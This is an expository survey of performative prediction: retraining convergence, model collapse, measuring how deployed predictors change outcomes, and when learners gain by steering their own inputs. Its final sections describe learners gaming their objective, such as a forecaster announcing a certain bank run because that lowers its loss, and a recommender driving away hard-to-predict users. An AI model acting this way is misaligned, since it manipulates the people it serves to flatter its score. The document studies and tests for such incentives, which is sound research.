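Training on all past data is the Follow-The-Leader rule, which is no-regret for squared error. In this example it predicts the average of all outcomes so far, and it settles where training on the latest data doesn't:

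| Round | Trained on the latest data | Trained on all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.505 |

Over 100 rounds, the models trained on all past data have an average loss of 0.275, so their mixture is stable to within 0.025. The models trained on the latest data have a loss of 1 in every round. Using all past data also helps the concert app. If it starts from 29 minutes and publishes the average of all travel times so far, it forecasts 32, 29 and then exactly 30, the stable value. When it published the latest travel time instead, its forecasts swung endlessly between 10 and 50.

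Several companies may also influence the same data, as competing navigation apps do. An earlier convergence result for this case requires the sum of the companies' squared ratios to be below 1, so it doesn't cover even four apps with a ratio of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo proved that if every company uses a no-regret method, the joint record of their models is a stable mixture, however many companies there are.

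The number of deployments is a practical obstacle. For squared error on a single number between 0 and 1, the general regret bound guarantees stability to within 0.001 only after about 10,000 deployments, while a large platform might manage a few dozen a year. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), describes a method that needs roughly $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters and a margin of $\epsilon$. With ten parameters and a margin of 0.001, that is about 70, apart from constants and smaller factors. If $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model.

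A stable model can still be a bad one. For example, the coin whose chance of heads responds to the prediction could have no bias of its own ($\mu = 0$) and a strong response ($\kappa = 0.8$). Retraining then converges to a prediction of 50%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads and has a loss of 0.25. A model that predicted heads with certainty for coins marked $+1$ and tails for the rest would be right 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.1. The stable model has the highest performative risk of any model in this example. Farina and Perdomo cite similar worst cases and say it is an open question when stable models are also optimal.

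### The link to DAgger

DAgger also trains on all past data, and its proof uses the same inequality, with policies $\pi_i$ in place of the models $\theta_i$. So if the learner is no-regret and the expert never takes control, the policies from a DAgger run form a performatively stable mixture. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Farina and Perdomo make this comparison.

The two arguments differ after the inequality. Ross and colleagues want one good policy, so they pick the one with the lowest loss. Farina and Perdomo keep the whole mixture, because the best single model may not be stable. In the example, 0.50 has the lowest loss of any prediction, but retraining on the data it induces gives a prediction of 1.

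Researchers in imitation learning connected their problem to equilibria before the term "performative stability" existed. In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied learning problems in which each round's loss depends continuously on the learner's current choice, motivated mainly by imitation learning. They measured *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each round with the best choice for that round, rather than with one choice for all rounds. They proved that bringing the average dynamic regret to zero is equivalent to finding a fixed point of the map from a policy to the best policy on the states it induces. That map is the retraining map $G$ of performative prediction, so its fixed points are the performatively stable models. They also proved that an efficient general method for finding such fixed points would efficiently solve every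 PPAD problem. Anagnostides and colleagues added the sharp threshold just above 1.

*Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning* (Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) applied this to methods such as DAgger. Exactly one policy is optimal on the states it visits if the curvature of the loss exceeds the rate at which the loss's slope changes as the policy shifts the states. In the notation used here, $\kappa\beta/\gamma < 1$ is enough. Gradient descent then converges to that policy, so the last policy is good, whereas DAgger's guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence.

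A sequence that settles on one stable model has both low ordinary regret and low dynamic regret, whereas a stable mixture requires only low ordinary regret. In the example without a stable model, ordinary regret falls to zero, but dynamic regret stays at about 0.25 per round because predicting each outcome perfectly would have given zero loss.

If an imitation learner can represent the expert's policy, that policy has zero loss on any states, so it is stable no matter how strongly the policy affects the states. A forecaster has no such guarantee when the outcomes depend on the forecast.

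### Stable signals

Training on all past data doesn't always make retraining converge. In the earlier example with the outcome $1 + 2\theta$, retraining on only the latest data diverges. Training on all past data gives successive predictions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which grow more slowly but still never converge. The mixture theorem doesn't apply here because the loss is unbounded.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth without destroying the useful information in the data. His example is a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. The average outcome for a video $x$ in round $t$ is

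$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = a\,f^*(x) + b\,f_t(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the current prediction and $f^*(x)$ is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The number $a$ is the strength of the signal and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. This linear response is the main assumption.

Retraining picks the prediction $p$ for each video that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] + c\,p^2$, where $c$ is the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives $p = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]/(1+c)$, and therefore

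$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,f^* + b\,f_t}{1+c}.$$

The model may also change how often each video appears, which makes no difference as long as every video stays in the data. If $|b| < 1+c$, each round multiplies the difference from the fixed point by $b/(1+c)$. The fixed point is $\frac{a}{1+c-b}f^*$, a rescaled copy of the signal.

Suppose the signal strength is 1 and the feedback is 2. Video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 minutes for A and 10 minutes for B.

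| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, penalty 4 | B, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.5 | 0.20 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 41.5 | 0.28 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 7 | 83.5 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 15 | 167.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 31 | 335.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Without a penalty, both predictions grow without limit and the initial mistake persists. With a penalty of 4, the better video has the higher prediction from round 5 on. The predicted watch times are still wrong, since visitors end up watching A for 1.67 minutes when the model predicts 0.33. The method is therefore better suited to ranking than to forecasting, although Hardt also shows how to calculate $b$ from three successive models and undo the rescaling.

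Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may eliminate meaningful equilibria. In this case, the equilibrium it removes is not useful. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are −1 minute for A and −0.5 for B, which are impossible watch times and rank the worse video first.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Under the same assumptions, this recovers the ranking from almost any starting predictions, for positive feedback of any strength. If the signal has strength 1 and the feedback has strength 9, the error (measured by the tangent of half the angle between prediction and signal) shrinks by at least 10% per round, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value can take up to 44 rounds.

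The assumption of a linear response is less restrictive than it looks, because for yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, only the log-odds need to respond linearly. The assumption that feedback is equally strong for every video matters more. Suppose A gets no feedback and B gets feedback of 4, perhaps because B has a more tempting thumbnail. With a penalty of 4, the predictions converge to $1/5 = 0.2$ for A and $0.5/1 = 0.5$ for B, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formula for uneven feedback shows that retraining still converges, but no longer to the quality ranking.

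### Language models trained on model-written text

A language model's output ends up on the web, where developers collect text to train later models. Hardt treats the distribution of real text as fixed. If a share $q$ of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest is real, each round of training multiplies the gap between the model's next-token probabilities and those of real text by $q$. With 90% model-written text, the gap falls to 35% of its initial size after ten rounds. If developers also keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and each halving multiplies the total number of rounds by about 1,000.

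With no real text ($q = 1$), the model in this analysis doesn't change, because the analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. These assumptions leave out the errors that cause *model collapse*, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models.

The best-known study of models trained on earlier models' output is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Rare cases disappear first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a topic, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample may never write about it. Later generations become increasingly uniform. The researchers proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the spread shrinks to zero.

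They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Performance got worse when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it.

The main reply was *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the old data, the error on real test stories rose. When they added the output to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. Using more model-written text without the original stories only slowed the rise in error, so the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the result.

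Their analysis of linear models shows why. If new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the first generation's error. If each generation trains on a larger dataset written entirely by models, the error added by generation $i$ shrinks like $1/i$, and the total after 100 generations is about 5 times the first generation's error. If all data accumulates, the added error shrinks like $1/i^2$, and the total is at most about 1.6 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

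*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It reports that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the model-written share shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of purely real data and counts a lasting gap in error as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the literature. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because those mostly assume that developers throw away all earlier data.

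*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, if the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. This holds even as the share of real data approaches zero. The paper also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training only on web pages that a model had rewritten did no harm, and a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch gave clearly worse results. A mix with one third textbooks eventually beat ordinary web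 text, while one with two thirds did worse. Rewriting may be safer because each page still carries information from a human source. The experiment covers only one generation of models, so it can't show whether small declines in quality accumulate.

By 2026, models had written a substantial minority of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August, and that the share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July, and on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The two studies differ in languages, detection methods and what they count. If a developer trained only on pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and the other 65% were real text,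 Hardt's formula would cut an earlier model's errors to about 4% of their original size after three rounds. This figure is rough, since developers filter their data and people edit what models write.

Average error can also hide the loss of rare cases, which Schaeffer and colleagues still regard as a serious risk. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a mild version of this loss when they trained image models on photographs of faces. Later generations of models still produced variation in major features such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, even though the training data included all the original photographs.

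## How much do deployed predictors change what they predict?

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly a model changes its data. The theorems treat that strength as known, so applying them requires measuring it. This means estimating how different predictions would causally affect outcomes, but each person gets only one prediction.

### What a log leaves open

Most organizations have a log of past cases, predictions and outcomes. The coin whose chance of heads responds to the prediction shows why this is seldom enough. Suppose the model has always predicted 75% for coins marked $+1$ (that is, $\theta = 0.25$), and these coins do land heads 75% of the time. The log then fits each of these explanations equally well:

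| Coin's own bias $\mu$ | Influence of the prediction $\kappa$ | Heads when the model predicts 75% | Heads if it predicted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 75% | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 60% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the explanations, because every coin marked $+1$ got the same prediction. Predicting 60% for a random half of these coins would, but it would take about 3,400 flips in each half to have an 80% chance of telling 72% from 75%.

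We also can't tell from the model's accuracy how much it changes the outcomes, because its prediction of 75% is exactly right in all three rows. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* makes the general point that a predictor can pass every statistical test on the data it induces, and so appear only to forecast well, while it drives the outcomes.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that if predictions affect outcomes and are a fixed function of the recorded features, a log can't identify their effect without further assumptions. They also describe three situations in which it can, provided that someone recorded the predictions:

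- The predictions contain some randomness, such as noise added to protect privacy, so similar people get different predictions.
- The model is more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes. If income affects repayment in a straight line but the bank's score curves with income, any curve in repayment must come from the score. This works only if the straight line is true.
- The predictions come in a few categories, so people just on either side of a cutoff are nearly identical but get different labels.

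In tests on census data with simulated effects, giving a new model the old predictions as an extra input kept its forecasts accurate after the predictor changed, provided one of these conditions held. When none held, the extra input made the forecasts worse.

A bank could assign interest rates at random, but regulation makes this difficult. The bank also never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that, with a fixed cutoff, the constants its retraining method needs can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. The paper estimates one of them from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Its lending experiments use a shift that the researchers specified, so they test the method, not how real borrowers respond.

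Doctors' decisions can likewise affect medical data without being visible in it. Caruana and colleagues describe a well-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A project in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records didn't show what happened to such patients without that care.

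Suppose that 8% of the asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 8% is right as long as nobody acts on it. If a hospital sends these patients home because of this prediction, the death rate rises to 20%. The misleading pattern came from doctors, not a model, but deploying the model would have caused a self-induced shift. The hospital examples in Fybish and Susnjak's review also illustrate what could happen without measuring how often it does.

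### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move the people it makes predictions about by changing its algorithm. Let $U$ be the people and $F$ the changes the firm could make. Let $z(u)$ be person $u$'s data now, and $z_f(u)$ the data that person would have after change $f$. Performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big],$$

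the average distance people would move under the change that moves them most. If $z$ records whether someone watches a certain video, and some new ranking would make 30 viewers in 100 start or stop watching it, then $P$ is at least 0.3. Any single change therefore gives a lower bound. An investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goals or define its market, which is notoriously difficult for digital platforms.

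Performative power differs from the sensitivity $\kappa$, which measures the distance between whole populations per unit of change in the model's parameters. If a new ranking makes 30 of 100 viewers start watching the video and 30 others stop, the viewing figures don't change, so the distance between the two populations is zero. But 60 viewers have changed their behavior, so $P$ is at least 0.6.

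The measure also bounds how much a firm can gain by steering its data instead of just predicting well. Suppose the firm trains a model on data collected under any past model, and that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $L_z$.

1. The data under any model is within $P$ of the current data, so the data under any two models is at most $2P$ apart. Switching a model from one dataset to another changes its loss by at most $2L_zP$.
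2. On the old data, the trained model has the lowest loss of all, so the performative optimum does no better there.
3. Moving the trained model from the old data to its own raises its loss by at most $2L_zP$. Moving the optimum from the old data to its own lowers its loss by at most the same amount.

The trained model's performative risk is therefore at most $4L_zP$ above the minimum. If the firm can change at most 1% of yes-or-no outcomes and $L_z = 1$, steering can lower the loss by at most 0.04. A large gain from steering thus requires high power, though a firm with high power may not steer.

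Competition can reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues analyze a market in which identical firms share the users equally. As the number of firms grows, each firm's power shrinks towards zero, and the model they all use approaches a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopolist's power and could choose the performative optimum.

### Moving a search result

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. The number of clicks such changes redirect reflects Google's performative power. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured it without Google's cooperation.

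The experiment used a purpose-built browser extension that rearranged the search results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random between the original page and six alternatives, which swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. This took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from a trial run gave no sign that users noticed the changes. Over five months, 85 volunteers supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

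Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. On searches that normally show a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower on a page with advertisements and boxes than when it was in first place on a page without them.

If the outcome is whether a user clicks the result that Google would have put first, Google's performative power is at least 0.27. The true figure could be much higher, because Google can do more than swap two results and because opposite reactions by different users cancel out in the average.

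In every order tested, the first result got the most clicks. A ranking based on raw clicks would therefore tend to preserve the existing order, and the researchers describe all the tested orders as close to performatively stable. But Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than the others did when placed there, so the original order also reflects relevance.

The volunteers were personal contacts who knew the purpose of the study, so the percentages may not hold for all users. The Commission's investigation had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK, which makes the result more credible. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to months of worse rankings. Some might switch search engines in that time.

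### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted students' chances of graduating from high school on time and labeled each student as low, moderate or high risk, so that schools could help those at high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using records of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

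In these records, 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and under 70% of high-risk students. Because the high-risk label went to students who were already less likely to graduate, the gap of more than 13 percentage points between the moderate-risk and high-risk groups doesn't measure the label's effect.

To isolate the label's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Students with a predicted chance of graduating below about 75.5% got the high-risk label, those between about 75.5% and 81.5% got the moderate-risk label, and those above about 81.5% got the low-risk label. Students just on either side of a cutoff should otherwise be almost alike, so a jump in the graduation rate there would be due to the label.

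| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates are in the direction one would expect if warnings help, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The full dataset is large, but few students were close enough to a cutoff to contribute to the estimates. If the true effect of the high-risk label is 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

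Farina and Perdomo nevertheless cite the Wisconsin research as empirical evidence of a jump in graduation at the cutoff. The 2023 estimates are compatible with either a jump or no jump. Farina and Perdomo's theoretical point about cutoffs doesn't depend on the Wisconsin evidence.

About two thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools then did. So if the label had no effect, schools may have offered help that didn't work, or no help at all.

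The scores were also too pessimistic. Among White students given about a 35% chance of graduating, around 80% graduated. Most of this 45-point gap is probably ordinary prediction error rather than an effect of the warnings, because it is far larger than any effect the study found plausible at the cutoff. However, the effect could be different for students so far below the cutoff.

A comparison at a cutoff can also overstate the total benefit. Suppose a counselor spends more time with students just below the cutoff and less with those just above it. If the graduation rate rises 2.4 points for students below and falls 2.4 points for those above, the jump at the cutoff is 4.8 points, but no more students graduate overall.

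Comparing people on either side of a cutoff can also miss harm. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) studies a merit scholarship with a cutoff. Getting the scholarship had a positive effect, but the prospect of having to qualify for it seems to have discouraged sixth-graders and lowered their later achievement. The comparison misses this effect because students on both sides faced the same incentive.

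### Patrols that find crime where they go

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. The patrols can distort the data because police discover some crimes only where they look.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published predictive policing algorithm to actual police records of drug crime in Oakland. The records were concentrated in a few neighborhoods, while estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. In a simulation, the algorithm would have sent police mainly to the neighborhoods that already dominated the records, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed, without having observed it in real patrols, that patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the targeted places. Under that assumption, the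 algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the loop with an urn in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). The urn contains balls for two neighborhoods, A and B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol that neighborhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball for the same neighborhood. Let $p$ be A's current share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each neighborhood. The expected number of balls added per day is then

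$$p\,\lambda_A \;\text{ for A}, \qquad (1-p)\,\lambda_B \;\text{ for B}.$$

If the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, new balls arrive, on average, in the same proportions as the old ones, so the shares don't tend towards one half. If biased records give A 80% of the balls at the start, its expected share stays at 80% forever, and the new data seems to confirm the biased records.

If A has slightly more crime, its share tends to 100%. With chances of 10% and 9%, a fair split would give A about 53% of the patrols, but the urn model eventually sends nearly all of them there. But this can be extremely slow. Starting from ten balls each and ignoring random variation, A's share reaches two thirds only after about 159,000 patrols. For small differences in crime, the bias in the starting records may matter more in practice than the runaway growth.

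Ensign and colleagues correct for this by adding a ball for a discovered crime only with a probability equal to the *other* neighborhood's share. The expected additions become $p(1-p)\lambda_A$ and $p(1-p)\lambda_B$. Their ratio is 10 to 9 for any $p$, so the shares approach the fair split. Including crimes that residents report, which don't depend on patrols in this way, weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

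The urn model assumes that patrols don't deter crime. A field experiment in Los Angeles randomly alternated between an algorithm's patrol maps and those of human analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler found no significant difference between the two in the racial and ethnic makeup of arrests. Two of them had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. The result doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts also worked from police records and could have been subject to the same loop. The program also focused on burglary and car theft, which victims often report themselves, so the loop should be weaker than for drug crime.

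### Effects that people share

An experiment that randomizes individuals can miss an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose the concert app shows its forecast to a random half of the drivers. The country road gets crowded and slows both groups equally, so comparing their travel times on that road shows no effect. The Google Maps experiment avoided this problem by changing the advice for a whole city on alternating days. But if drivers take weeks to change their habits, daily alternation will miss much of that change.

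The choice of design therefore depends on which effect matters:

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of one fixed model | Accuracy on the data that arose | Whether the predictions caused the outcomes |
| Random changes for each case, as in the search experiment | Immediate average effect, and a lower bound on performative power | Shared effects and slow adaptation |
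| Alternating days for a whole city, as with Google Maps | Immediate effects, including shared ones | Slow adaptation |
| Comparison at a cutoff, as in Wisconsin | Effect of a label on people near the cutoff | Effects far from the cutoff, or on both sides of it |
| Simulation, as with the Oakland patrols | What follows from the assumed response | Whether people respond that way |

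## When does a learner gain by changing its own inputs?

A firm's performative power limits how much its model can gain by changing the data rather than by predicting it better. But many learners never make this gain, even when it would be large, because their training method doesn't push them towards it.

### Two parts of the gradient

Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the model influences its data, its parameters $\theta$ enter the loss $L(\theta \mid \theta)$ twice, once through the predictions and once through the data. The gradient therefore has two parts:

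$$\nabla L(\theta \mid \theta) = \Big[\underbrace{\nabla_B L(B \mid A)}_{\text{prediction part}} + \underbrace{\nabla_A L(B \mid A)}_{\text{data part}}\Big]_{A = B = \theta}.$$

A small change to the model can affect its loss through learning (predicting the data as it stands) and through steering (moving the data). Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) point out in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* that retraining by gradient steps accounts only for learning. Full retraining also leaves out steering, since it treats the latest data as fixed.

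For the coin whose chance of heads responds to the prediction, with $\mu = \kappa = 0.2$, the prediction part is $1.6\theta - 0.4$ and the data part is $-0.4\theta$:

| $\theta$ | Prediction part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.080 | −0.120 | −0.040 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

When the total is negative, raising $\theta$ lowers the loss. Retraining stops at 0.25, where the prediction part is zero. A learner that also follows the data part continues to 0.333, where the two parts cancel.

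Izzo and colleagues want learners to lower their loss by changing their own inputs. They argue that training should aim for a low loss after deployment, and that a stable model can fall far short of this. In one of their examples, the loss is $z\theta$, and the average of the data $z$ depends on the model $\theta$. If that average is $2\theta + 1$, the stable model is $\theta = -0.5$ and has a loss of 0, no better than $\theta = 0$. The optimum is $\theta = -0.25$, with a loss of −0.125.

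Their method, performative gradient descent, estimates the data part from past deployments. It assumes that the data follows a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, whose average moves with the model. It compares the averages under the last few models to estimate how fast the data responds, then uses that to calculate the data part. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later work that extends this to populations that respond slowly, by estimating the loss a model will have once people have finished responding.

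Krueger and colleagues study the opposite case, in which nobody wants the learner to change its data but the training method pushes it to do so.

### Learning by trial and error

A learner can follow the data part without estimating it. Suppose the owner of the coin model tries $\theta = 0.24$ and $\theta = 0.26$, flips many coins with each, and keeps the value with the lower average loss. The losses are 0.1886 and 0.1866, so the owner keeps 0.26, and repeating the procedure leads to 0.333. An ordinary gradient step on the data from 0.26 would lower $\theta$, back towards 0.25. The data is the same in both cases, but the comparison favors 0.26 because using that value made the coins more predictable, whereas the gradient step treats the coins as fixed.

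In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson sort methods for training a probability forecaster by whether they reward forecasts for influencing the outcome. Gradient steps on the score of each observed outcome do not, and they lead to forecasts that match the probabilities they cause. Policy gradients can reward this influence because they reinforce whatever forecasts scored well. So can a table that records the average score of each possible forecast, or a search over learning algorithms that compares their total loss. These arguments are theoretical and assume that training finds what it rewards.

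How soon the data responds also matters. The coin reacts before the learner gets its score, so even a myopic learner can profit by trial and error. If the effect comes only at later steps, the learner's training has to cover those steps as well:

| Training method | Effects on the data that it can reward |
|---|---|
| Repeated retraining, or gradient steps on observed outcomes | None |
| Trial and error with immediate scores | Those that arrive before the score |
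| Reinforcement learning over a long horizon | Immediate and later ones |
| Selection among deployed learners | Those that build up before the comparison |

A learner can sometimes reduce its loss by making a harmful forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumptions about how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the probability of a run that results from publishing them. Under squared error, the 10% forecast has an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 100% causes a run with probability 94.6%, so its expected loss is 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A system that minimized its expected loss would therefore announce a certain bank run,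 although an accurate forecast of 10% was available.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that if the response of outcomes to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the outcome's true probability, except perhaps when that probability is 0 or 1.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use three pairs of terms to distinguish what would raise a learner's score from what the learner learns to do. In their example, a recommender could score better by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

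| Term | Meaning | In the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Present (or absent) | The behavior would improve the score | Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others |
| Revealed (or hidden) | With enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance | Training takes account of who comes back |
| Pursued (or eschewed) | The learner shows the behavior | Hard-to-predict users leave because of what it recommends |

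Training can hide a learner's incentive to change its inputs, for example by rewarding the recommender only for the current click. Even when training reveals the incentive, the learner may not pursue it, because it can't work out which recommendations drive people away or because it gains more by improving its predictions.

Hiding incentives is common in machine learning. For example, engineers keep test data out of training so that a model can't gain by memorizing the answers. The incentive still exists, and a change to the training setup can reveal it even if the model and the score stay the same. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding the incentive to change users' tastes doesn't give the system an incentive to preserve them. They usually prefer to leave out that second incentive too, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to a good argument.

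It is hard to show that an incentive is hidden, because a learner that doesn't act on it may just be too weak or undertrained. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any revealed incentive.

### A worse prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, a model has no inputs and predicts two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for each. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, unless the model's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case $y_1$ is zero.

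Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ raises the expected squared error by 0.25 now and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, a model that always predicts zero has a total expected error of 2 per step, and a model that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an error of 1.25. The incentive exists whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent shouldn't find this, because each step moves the prediction for $y_2$ towards the current value of $y_2$, which is zero on average, without accounting for the benefit at the next step. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

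### A dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the learner itself, one step earlier. The reward depends on its last action and its current one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous step, cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns an average of 0 per step, one that always defects earns −1/2, and one that alternates earns −1/4. Defecting once in a run of cooperation raises the current reward from 0 to 1/2, but the next cooperation then earns −1 instead of 0.

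The learner's policy is a single number, its probability of defecting. It learns with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and it counts only the immediate reward. For a fixed policy, each action is drawn independently of the last one, so the probability that the last action was cooperation is the same whether the learner now defects or cooperates. Defecting therefore earns 1/2 more immediate reward on average, and the learner should drift towards defection.

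A learner passes the test by defecting, even though cooperating earns more. The test checks whether a learner that was meant to be myopic is myopic, and a myopic learner has no reason to give up reward now for better inputs later.

### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second learning process that adjusts the learners themselves. They used population-based training, with each learner in its own copy of the environment. The outer loop repeats these steps:

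1. Let every learner train for $T$ steps, the *interval*.
2. Score each learner. In both unit tests, the score is the result on the last step of the interval alone.
3. Overwrite the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20%.
4. Make small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

Many outer loops adjust only the settings, but this one also copies the learned parameters, so it can directly spread a policy that changes its own inputs.

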